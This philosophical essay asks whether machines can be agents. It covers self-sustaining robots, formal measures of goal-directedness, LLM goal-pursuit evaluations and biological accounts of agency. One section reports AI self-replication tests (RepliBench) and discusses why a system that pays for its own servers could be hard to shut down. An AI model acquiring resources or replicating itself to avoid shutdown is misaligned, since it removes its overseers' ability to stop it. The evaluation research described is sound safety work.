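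The Johns Hopkins Beast could find an ordinary wall socket and recharge itself, but a power company supplied the electricity. The Computer History Museum's *The Beast* dates the machine to 1961. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hopkins Beast* describes how it wandered along white hallways, using sonar to stay in the middle, until its batteries ran low. It then looked for the black cover of an outlet, plugged itself in by feel with a special arm, and resumed its patrol once recharged. The engineers at the university's Applied Physics Laboratory regarded recharging and coping with obstacles as the machine's two survival mechanisms.

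Other robots have generated their own electricity instead of drawing it from a socket. From the early 2000s, Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues in Bristol built a series called EcoBot that ran on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons that a circuit can use. EcoBot-II ran on dead flies, which gave it so little power that it moved in short bursts and waited a long time between them to build up charge. EcoBot-III, which the group described in 2010, also collected its own food and water in a test arena and got rid of its waste.

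A living thing replaces its parts as well as its fuel. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in July 2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues tried to give robots something like this ability. Their building block is a bar with a magnet at each end that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Six bars joined into flat shapes and then folded into a tetrahedron, which picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick and went down a slope about two-thirds faster with it. In another experiment, a robot dropped a bar that was shutting down as if its battery had run out, and replaced it with a nearby bar whose battery a person had charged.

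Wyder told Columbia Engineering that true autonomy requires robots to sustain themselves physically as well as think for themselves. His robots did not think for themselves. In every physical experiment, a person controlled them from a keyboard, either directly or by starting a fixed routine, and folding the tetrahedron took the operator a good deal of practice. The robots could replace their own parts but had hardly any operational autonomy, while Elsie, which steered itself, could not replace any of its parts. So a machine can have the ability to sustain itself or to direct its own behaviour without having much of the other.

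### Could an AI system pay its own way?

A language model runs on computers that belong to somebody, so its closest equivalent to finding food would be acquiring computing power and the money to pay for it. Researchers test for this because a system that managed it could be hard to shut down. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests the skills a system would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. The models tested could set themselves up on rented computers, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to keep copies running for long periods. The researchers concluded that these models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly. In December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a success rate of about 60 per cent on its self-replication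 tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023, though these tests took place in controlled, simplified settings.

Earning money takes other skills. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. Claude lost money, partly because it sold some items below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Later that year, Anthropic reported that newer models were doing better.

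None of these tests showed a system covering its own costs with money it earned. But the tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, so the failures are a poor guide to what a current system could do.

### Acting and being stopped

Suppose an AI system earned enough to rent its own servers. It would be harder to stop than when a company paid the bill. But if setting prices and haggling with customers did not count as acting when the company paid, it is hard to see why they would count once the system paid for the servers.

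Whether a system acts is a separate question from whether people could stop it by cutting the power. A wildfire can spread to new fuel without help and may keep burning despite every attempt to put it out, but it is not an agent. Soldiers in a besieged castle will have to surrender when their food runs out, but they can do a great deal until then. The Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988, spread to thousands of computers and ran on electricity that their owners paid for. It was hard to get rid of, but few people would call it much of an agent.

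Cutting the power is also harder than it sounds. People have to know which computers the system is running on and, as Wiener warned, realise in time that they should switch it off. They must also be willing to lose whatever else those computers are doing. These are good reasons to care about where an AI system gets its energy, even if its energy source does not settle whether it is an agent.

A defender of the argument can reply that a system that rents a server is still far from self-sufficient. Technicians have to replace its failed disks, and other people run the power stations and the factories that make its chips. If they all stopped working, the system would soon stop too, however much money it had. A bacterium in a pond, by contrast, lives on food that nobody made for it.

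This is true of AI systems today, and it gives people a kind of control that does not depend on knowing which machine to unplug. It may not always be true. Wyder and colleagues doubt that human engineers will be able to maintain the growing number of robots in the long run, so they want robots to look after themselves.

But something can depend on an industry that people run and still act. Domestic silkworms live on leaves that farmers bring them, and the adult moths can no longer fly, so they would probably die out without the silk industry. The caterpillars still crawl to the leaves and eat them. Kauffman's model of an agent is a bacterium, and many bacteria live in the human gut, where their food depends on what the person eats. Kauffman would have no reason to deny that the ones that swim towards this food are acting on their own behalf.

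## Is pursuing a goal enough to make something an agent?

A silkworm that crawls to a leaf and eats it seems to act in pursuit of a goal. On one influential view, a system is an agent if it pursues a goal and adjusts its behavior as circumstances change, whatever it is made of and whoever switched it on. On this view, a machine can be an agent even if people start it and supply its power, and some machines probably already are. But supporters of the view have to explain what pursuing a goal is, and it is surprisingly hard to do this without implying that a falling stone pursues one.

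### Dennett's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the problem by distinguishing three ways we predict what things will do. In what he called the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and our knowledge of how the thing is put together. In the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants. A person playing against a chess computer cannot follow the currents in its circuits, but she can predict that it will take her undefended queen, because it "wants" to win.

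Dennett thought that if we can reliably predict a system's behavior in this way, it has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them. This test excludes some things, such as a lectern, because saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is would not help us predict anything about it that we didn't already know.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's other examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's physics from the start. The thermostat is harder to classify, and Dennett described it as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. We can say that it turns on the heating whenever the temperature falls below the setting, or that it wants the room to be at that temperature. The two descriptions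 are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions. So if we judge agency by usefulness for prediction, a thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, which many people find hard to believe.

The worry that goals are too easy to find is older than Dennett's work. In a 1943 paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explained purpose as behaviour directed at a final condition, often with the help of feedback. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) that almost anything can be described as seeking a goal in this sense. He pointed out that the 1943 paper required the object to reach a definite "correlation" with something else but never defined the word, which he took to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, a river reaches a definite correlation with the sea, and a dropped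 plate with the floor. Taylor also noted that the paper defined behaviour so broadly that a perfectly still object would be "behaving" if other things moved around it.

Requiring feedback excludes the plate, but it may not exclude enough. If you push a marble up the side of a bowl, gravity pulls it back towards the bottom, and the further you push it, the harder gravity pulls. It is not obvious why the thermostat should count as pursuing a goal if the marble doesn't.

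In 1996 Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed a definition to separate agents from ordinary programs. They wrote that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that what it does affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because the payslips it prints do not normally affect the data it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. But Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat passes, as an agent of the simplest kind. They therefore cannot have meant much by "own", since the thermostat's agenda is whatever its manufacturer built in and its owner set on the dial.

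### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two families of explanations for a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation is a rule that connects inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever is best for reaching it. If we think at the outset that the system is equally likely to be either, Bayes' rule gives:

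P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals it might have, and D is the probability of that behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules it might follow. The averaging partly answers Taylor. We can always invent a goal that fits what a thing has done, but a theory that allows every possible goal has to spread its probability thinly over all of them, so it gains little when one fits.

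Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as a device, it follows a rule that sets its next move based only on its last move and what is in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such rules. If it is described as an agent, it is heading for one of the four balloons and occasionally makes mistakes.

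When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation fitted better by a factor of more than 200 million. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation fitted better by a factor of about 900. The agent explanation also fitted better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple device would have been very unlikely to get there at all. The device explanation fitted better for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, although someone watching might have thought it wanted to avoid walls.

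In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation classified the triangle as an agent only if changes of goal were allowed, and otherwise as a device. The result therefore depends on which explanations the observer thinks to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. In their view, any physical system can be described as an agent or as a device, and the question is how much sense it makes to call it an agent.

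### Reversing the wires

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, criticise this approach for looking only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe achieves the goal of stopping the water as well as anything could, but it would not do anything differently if the pipe were wider. They also note that when a system can do only two or three things, naming a goal is no simpler than listing its behaviour.

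*Discovering Agents* proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A policy is a rule that connects what a system observes to what it does.

They illustrate this with a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle, with cheese at one end, and chooses to go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the opposite way, so choosing left now gives the better chance, 0.7. If the mouse has enough tries to discover this and starts choosing left, it is an agent with respect to the cheese.

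The same method can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. Suppose the experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater has changed so that it cools the room. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees might send a "heat" signal whenever the room is colder than that. An electrician then rewires it so that the signal turns on a cooler. When the room is at 18 degrees, the thermostat sends the signal and the temperature drops to 17, so it sends the signal again. It will keep cooling the room for as long as the cooler works, because it doesn't check whether the signal is having the right effect. On this definition it is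 not an agent, even if it worked well before the rewiring.

Suppose a controller that learns by trial and error replaces the thermostat. During training, it tries sending and not sending the signal at different temperatures, and it gets a higher score the closer the room stays to 20 degrees. It ends up with the same policy as the thermostat. If its engineers then stop the training and someone reverses the wiring, the controller will freeze the room too. But if they train it again in the rewired room, sending the signal when it is cold will lower the score, and the controller will learn to send it only when the room is too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the trained policy is generally not an agent by itself, but that the whole training process is one.

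Counting the designers as part of the system also changes whether the thermostat qualifies as an agent. If the designers had known about the wiring, they would have built a thermostat that sends its signal when the room is too warm. The thermostat and its designers would therefore have adapted, so together they are an agent. But people do all of the adapting, which fits Arthur Samuel's view that a machine's intentions are really its programmer's. The retrained controller fits his view less well. People choose the score and start the training, but nobody has to work out the new policy or even know that the wiring has changed.

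The definition has awkward results for some animals. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the sea. Where there are street lamps, many crawl inland and die. The hatchlings do not change their behaviour when crawling towards the light has a different effect, although natural selection might change it over many generations. Strictly applied, the definition would treat a hatchling like the thermostat, at least in this behaviour, and would treat the hatchling plus evolution as the agent. Kenton and colleagues might accept this, since they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. But it seems odd to say that a turtle struggling across a beach is not doing anything.

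Language models are difficult to classify for another reason. Their parameters usually stay fixed while people use them, so they resemble the controller after its training has stopped. But if we tell a capable model in its instructions that the "heat" switch now cools the room, it can choose the other switch without retraining. We could say that it has changed its policy or that it has one enormous fixed policy that already covered this case, and the definition does not settle which description to use.

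### Putting a number on it

Kenton's definition gives a yes or a no, but goal-directedness might come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, go back to Dennett and measure how much better we can predict a system if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. For a single decision, their measure is:

goal-directedness = E[log π(d | s)] − log(1/n)

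Here, s is what the system observes, d is what it does, and n is the number of options it has. The prediction π comes from a model that gives higher probability to options that serve the goal. A setting controls how much higher, and we use the value that predicts best. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The last term subtracts the score for random guessing.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random guess, the average is log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options,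 and one that chose at random would score zero. The score is also zero for any goal that the system cannot affect.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. The rewired thermostat reliably makes the room worse, so it would score as high as a normal one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such cases could get a negative score instead. They also concede that the measure describes a system only in the conditions it has encountered, and they suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to tell real goals from apparent ones.

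They tested the measure on simulated systems that moved around a grid with a cliff along one edge. Scores fell towards zero as the systems made more random moves. Scores for the official goal also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, although the systems still did as well as possible. This is because reaching the target is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it when most routes lead there.

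Taylor's objection also applies to the choice of what to measure. Any system whose behaviour involves no chance gets the maximum score if we take its goal to be behaving exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this, and say it would not be very informative to measure how directed a language model is towards the text it writes. We need to choose an effect outside the system's own actions, such as the temperature of a room. If the system is pursuing a different effect that we did not think to measure, its score will be misleadingly low.

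### Does it depend on who is looking?

Every method so far depends on something the observer has to choose. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude that whether a system is an agent can be settled only relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of such choices. They take four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice.

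An agent must have a boundary, but when a man feels his way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of him or as part of his surroundings. An agent must be the source of its own actions, but Kenton and colleagues found that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. It must have a goal, but we can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. It must also adapt, but a policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if we count any change in output, but not if we count only changes in the policy itself.

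Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too strong. Whether a train passenger is moving depends on whether we measure her speed against the train or the track, but once we choose, there is a right answer, and one choice is usually more useful than the other. Abel and colleagues admit that they do not know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness might provide one. On that principle, attributing a goal to the rock is a poor choice because it does not help anyone predict what the rock will do.

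Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They also distrust tests based on behaviour alone, because the best poker player at the table can lose with bad cards, and systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. They propose looking at how a system processes information. Some systems simply react, others have a memory but always use it in the same way, and others change how they process information as a result of what they have done. They think only systems of this last kind could be agents, though not all of them are. An ordinary thermostat fails this test, but part of their case against it is that most people would not want to call it an agent, which is a weak argument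 against someone who does.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from a system's behaviour or by searching for goals inside it. It recommends instead studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting systems.

These disputes have little to do with starting or power, which matters for the question of whether machines are inert. None of the tests includes a condition about who turned the system on. A critic can argue that a thermostat is not an agent because its policy is fixed or because it lacks memory, but a machine that learns may have neither fault.

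### Towers, keys and doors

Researchers have also tried to measure how language models pursue goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. A model that builds a bad tower may be bad at building towers, or it may not have bothered to measure the blocks properly. They define goal-directedness as:

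GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if the result was poor. If random choices give a tower 15 centimetres high, and the model is capable of 17 but manages 16, it scores 0.5.

The tests took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. To find R*, the researchers first had the model estimate the height of one block in a separate task. They then simulated a builder that made estimation errors of the same size and always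 picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers move by move, while a fifth of its moves went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. In the last task, the model had to do all this and also measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when the whole task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that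 it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not come close to using its full abilities. The scores are not a good guide to current systems, because these models are now old and the researchers could not systematically test the reasoning models of the time, which often made up the simulated world's replies.

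A high score also would not show that something is an agent. A working thermostat has one ability and uses it every time, so it would presumably score 1. The formula measures how fully a system uses its abilities on a task, and it is most informative about systems that could perform below their ability.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it tried to reach a goal square in mazes of different sizes. It chose the best move less often when mazes were larger or had more walls. But rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as going right.

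Some mazes had a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in about 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in an identical maze without a key.

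The researchers also trained separate programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing approximately where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. The internal activity held more information about the layout and later steps before the model reasoned about its move, and more about the next step afterwards. This is better evidence of goal pursuit than behaviour alone, because it suggests the model used information about where the goal was. But it makes the useless keys more puzzling. The model may have learned from its training text that a key in a maze is usually worth having, or it may have been distracted.

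### Whose goal is it?

Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. The models may also have had other aims from their training, such as keeping answers short or finishing quickly. A model that measured each block once may have been careless about the tower, or it may have been efficiently pursuing one of those other aims.

A test that found every goal a system pursues would still not show whether any of them was the system's own. When a taxi driver takes someone to the airport, assuming that he is trying to get there helps predict his route, but his passenger chose the destination. The driver has his own reasons for going, such as earning a living. A self-driving taxi could take the same route, avoid the same roadworks and get the same score on the test, whether or not it had any goal besides the one its passenger entered.

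## Does agency require a living body?

Some philosophers and biologists think a living thing has goals of its own because it will stop existing unless it does certain things. They argue that a machine has nothing to lose in this way and so has no goals of its own. For example, a self-driving taxi is no worse off if it never reaches the airport, while a driver who never completed a trip would soon have trouble paying for food.

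### The watch and the tree

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of this view in section 65 of his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which contrasts a watch with an organism. The parts of a watch move one another but don't make one another, and a watch cannot replace a missing wheel, repair itself or produce other watches. A tree makes leaves from water and air, and the leaves feed the tree. In Kant's terms, a watch has only motive power, while an organism also has formative power, which organises matter that had no such organisation before.

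Kant thought that people cannot make sense of organisms without thinking of them as having purposes, but he attributed this to the limits of human understanding. In *Critique of Judgment §§75-77*, he wrote that it would be "too presumptuous" to judge that nature could not produce organisms through mechanism alone. He was less open-minded about how life began. In *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, a later part of the same book, he agreed with the naturalist Johann Blumenbach that it was contrary to reason for life to have arisen from lifeless matter. Most biologists now think that it did. Kant's contrast between watches and trees describes a real difference, but it leaves open whether people could build something with formative power.

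### Needing to keep going

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas explained why forming oneself might be connected to having goals. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism's materials constantly break down, and it exists only as long as its metabolism keeps replacing them. Barandiaran and colleagues quote his remark about metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

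In 1953 Jonas published a critique of cybernetics, including the account of purpose that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had given ten years earlier. He accepted that feedback could steer a torpedo to a ship, but he thought the torpedo carried out a purpose without having one. He argued that a machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism has to keep going to exist. A torpedo can lie unused in its rack and still exist, but an animal that lies still for long enough will starve. This difference is a better reason to call machines inert than the fact that somebody has to start them.

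Bacterial spores are a difficulty for Jonas. When food runs out, some bacteria turn into spores, whose metabolism almost stops, and these can start growing again many years later. A spore is rather like a switched-off machine. Jonas could reply that a spore will not last forever, and that the bacterium that grows from it must feed or die. That seems right, but it means an organism can exist for a long time without sustaining itself, as long as it has needs when it is active.

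In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact description of how living things make themselves. They called this process autopoiesis, from the Greek words for self and making. Their standard example was a cell. The cell takes in nutrients through its membrane, and its enzymes turn some of them into fatty molecules called lipids, which assemble into more membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and nutrients close enough together to react. If it burst, the enzymes would drift apart and the cell would stop making lipids. If the enzymes failed, nothing would repair the membrane as it decayed. Calderonio's imaginary factory also turns materials into a product, but it makes cars rather than its own parts.

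Maturana and Varela described living things as a kind of machine. At first, they regarded purpose as something that observers add when they describe an organism, and they did not think that autopoiesis gave organisms goals. Varela later changed his mind, in an article he wrote with Andreas Weber that drew on Kant and Jonas.

Suppose a cell rebuilds its membrane for as long as conditions allow and dies when they no longer do, but does nothing to improve its chances. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live*, explains that this is why Ezequiel Di Paolo, a researcher on cognition and robotics, distinguishes autopoiesis, or self-production, from adaptivity. An adaptive cell can register that its situation is getting worse and respond while there is still time. Di Paolo thinks that only a system with this ability can be an agent.

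### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues, including Di Paolo, developed these ideas into a definition that requires an agent to meet three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Jonas similarly thought that all artefacts get their identity from people. But if everything needed an observer to distinguish it, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore distinguish themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues think a thing does this by being a network of processes, such as a cell, in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

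Interactional asymmetry means the system does some of the adjusting itself, as a gliding bird does when it adjusts its wings. A kitten whose mother pulls it close gets the warmth it needs, but the mother does the adjusting, so the kitten has not acted.

Normativity means that the system regulates its behaviour by norms that come from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. A Parkinson's tremor does not meet it either, because it follows no norm of the patient's.

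Barandiaran and colleagues classify only one of the three systems in the table, the bacterium, but their general remarks about robots suggest how they would judge the other two.

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes: it makes its own enzymes and membrane | Yes: it changes how its flagella turn, and so where it goes | Yes: it needs the sugar to keep its metabolism going |
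| A robot vacuum that starts itself | No: its parts do not make or repair one another | Yes, in a limited way: it steers and decides when to clean | No: it will last just as long in a dusty room |
| A program in a data centre whose copies restart one another after a crash | Doubtful: the copies support one another, but none of them runs down alone | Yes: it moves work between computers and opens connections | No: engineers set its targets |

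The data-centre program comes somewhat close to individuality because each copy monitors the others and restarts any that crash, which looks like the network in the definition. But a single copy would keep running if left alone on a working computer. An engineer could also save it to a disk, delete it and restore it a year later without losing anything, whereas a cell's enzymes begin to break down as soon as the cell stops replacing them. The computers do wear out, but technicians, not the program, maintain them.

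The boundaries of a system are not always so clear. Tomczyk describes an objection about the kitten from the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins. If we count the mother and her kittens as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside that system, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. By the same reasoning, we could count the program, its computers and the technicians as one system that maintains itself. Whether the building contains an agent would then depend partly on where we set the system's boundaries.

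### Groups, queues and people with phones

Barandiaran and colleagues think that being alive and having to regulate one's dealings with the world is enough for agency, but may not be necessary. The processes that sustain one another could be patterns of nerve activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions.

Tomczyk uses this opening to argue that some systems are agents even though they are not alive as a whole. One kind consists of a person and a device. When someone works out a problem on a computer, what she types affects what the program shows her, which affects what she types next. Tomczyk thinks that if the person and the device are connected closely enough, we can treat them as a single agent. The person supplies the intention, but the process that carries it out involves both.

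The other kind is a group, such as a queue. People in a queue follow a norm that nobody outside it has to enforce, and together they can influence a newcomer's behaviour in ways that no single member could. But John Mingers, who writes on systems theory, objects that a group does not produce its members the way a cell produces its parts, and that members can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this problem by treating acts of communication as the parts of a group, each prompting further communication. Mingers replies that this does not explain how communication arises from the people communicating.

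Tomczyk's examples show at most that an agent need not consist entirely of living parts. She accepts that their living members enable these systems to meet the conditions. If everyone who worked for a company or dealt with it disappeared, it would no longer matter to the company whether it went bankrupt. Her paper does not cover systems with no living parts, though she does not rule out that somebody will build an artificial agent one day. She expects that it would work just like an organism without being biologically alive.

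### Jaeger on organisms and algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) is much less willing to make exceptions. He thinks even the term "AI agent" is a misnomer, because organisms differ from algorithms in three ways that more data and computing power will not change.

Organisms manufacture themselves. A cell's first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. Jaeger borrows Jonas's phrase "needful freedom" to describe how a cell partly determines what it does but must constantly work to stay alive.

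Organisms also have no separate hardware and software. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines, and the program does not make the machine that runs it. In a cell, the genes encode the enzymes that read and copy the genes. Those enzymes work only after they have folded into the right shape, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains.

Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and where they first have to work out which problem they face. An algorithm runs in a small world of code and data, where people have already defined every problem, at least implicitly.

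Jaeger concludes that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". In his view, this includes language models, which carry out a task that people specified, completing text, even if their training is so broad that it is hard to see what anyone told them to do.

Jaeger admits that programs can imitate self-manufacture. The mathematician John von Neumann designed self-copying patterns on a grid, and other researchers have written programs whose operations rewrite their own rules. Jaeger thinks such simulations will always leave something out, and he points out that current AI systems do not work this way in any case. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google have argued that "life is inherently computational", as Gardels (2026) reports in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. If they are right, there is no sharp line between organisms and algorithms.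 Jaeger replies that people can simulate almost any physical process on a computer, but this does not make the process a computation.

Jaeger's claim about large worlds is easier to test, and it now looks doubtful. He wrote that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous or badly defined problems, and that a purely formal system contains no double entendres. Language models now routinely explain puns and make reasonable guesses about what a vague request means. Jaeger can call this mimicry, but if he would do so however well a system did, his claim is no longer a prediction about what algorithms will be unable to do.

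Jaeger accepts that a bacterium is drawn to sugar because it inherited receptors shaped by natural selection, not because it chose that goal. His claim about goals must therefore be that swimming towards sugar keeps the bacterium alive, whereas completing a sentence does nothing to keep a language model in existence.

### Do computers do anything?

The philosopher Alva Noë makes an even stronger claim in *Rage against the machine*, writing that computers "don't actually do anything" and "don't even compute". In his view, people do things with computers, as they do with pencils.

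Noë's argument starts from the difficulty of human activities. Someone learning the piano has to adapt her hands and posture to a machine that other people designed, and he thinks music comes out of her struggle with it. People who speak a language also argue about what words mean, and they change the language by doing so. Noë traces all this to what Jonas called irritability, meaning that living things are open to disturbance, and disturbance makes them care about what happens. In his view, computers make moves in human games but have no concerns of their own and "make no new games".

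Taken literally, the remark about games is false. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented a board game, Yavalath, which a publisher later sold. Noë could reasonably reply that Browne wanted a new game and Ludi did not, but his argument would then depend on computers' lack of concern, not on any inability to produce something new.

Noë also seems to switch between two standards for acting. If acting requires the kind of resistance a pianist shows, then bacteria and most animals do not act either, since they do not question how they swim or hunt. If irritability is enough, he would need to explain why no machine could meet that much lower standard.

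Goddu, Noë and Thompson make a related argument about language models in *LLMs don’t know anything*, a reply to a paper that had credited these models with a kind of knowledge. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People use these things to navigate and calculate. They argue that a language model likewise performs people's tasks and none of its own, and that it would be better to say that language models "do not really do anything at all".

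They add that predicting what comes next is different from understanding what causes it. Someone who repeatedly sees green, then yellow, then red light on her wall can predict the next colour without realising there is a traffic light outside. They think people learn about causes by making things happen. This is a fair point about a system that only observes, but a language model that runs as an AI agent also changes things and receives the results. It can edit a program, run it and check whether the error has gone, which is closer to switching off the traffic light than to watching the wall.

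Language models may be tools, but a thing can be a tool and an agent at once. A guide dog takes its owner where he wants to go and stops at kerbs because people trained it to, but it is certainly acting. Goddu and colleagues would presumably say that the dog, unlike a map, has a life and needs of its own. That is a good answer, but it means that the dog's agency depends on its needs, regardless of whether someone is using it.

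### Machines with something to lose

If needs are decisive, engineers could try to build machines that have them. In 1948 the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a device made of four connected units, each with a moving needle. When a needle left its safe range, the unit changed its own wiring at random until the needle came back.

Di Paolo used a similar idea in a simulated robot in 2000. Each of its artificial neurons had a preferred range of activity, and a neuron's connections changed only when its activity left that range. He used simulated evolution to produce robots that approached lights while keeping their neurons within range. He then swapped the left and right light sensors. At first the robots turned away from the lights, much as a rewired thermostat goes on cooling a cold room. But the swap pushed neurons out of their preferred range, so their connections began to change,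 and some of the robots eventually approached the lights again, although they had never encountered swapped sensors during their evolution.

These robots adapted to stay within limits, but failure would have had no consequences for them. The limits mattered only because Di Paolo had programmed the neurons to respond to them. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who study the brain, proposed in 2019 that robots should have something real to lose. They suggested giving robots soft, sensor-filled bodies that could tear and that the robots would have to protect. Three years later, with Hartmut Neven of Google, they described a neural network for recognising images whose decisions affected its own ability to learn. It performed better than an ordinary network when the experimenters kept changing the right answers.

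A programmer can also simulate the making of a body. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model in which a particle on a grid turned its neighbours into links. The links formed a membrane around the particle, and when one decayed, a new one could fill the gap. But the links decayed only because a rule in the program made them decay, and without that rule they would have stayed intact.

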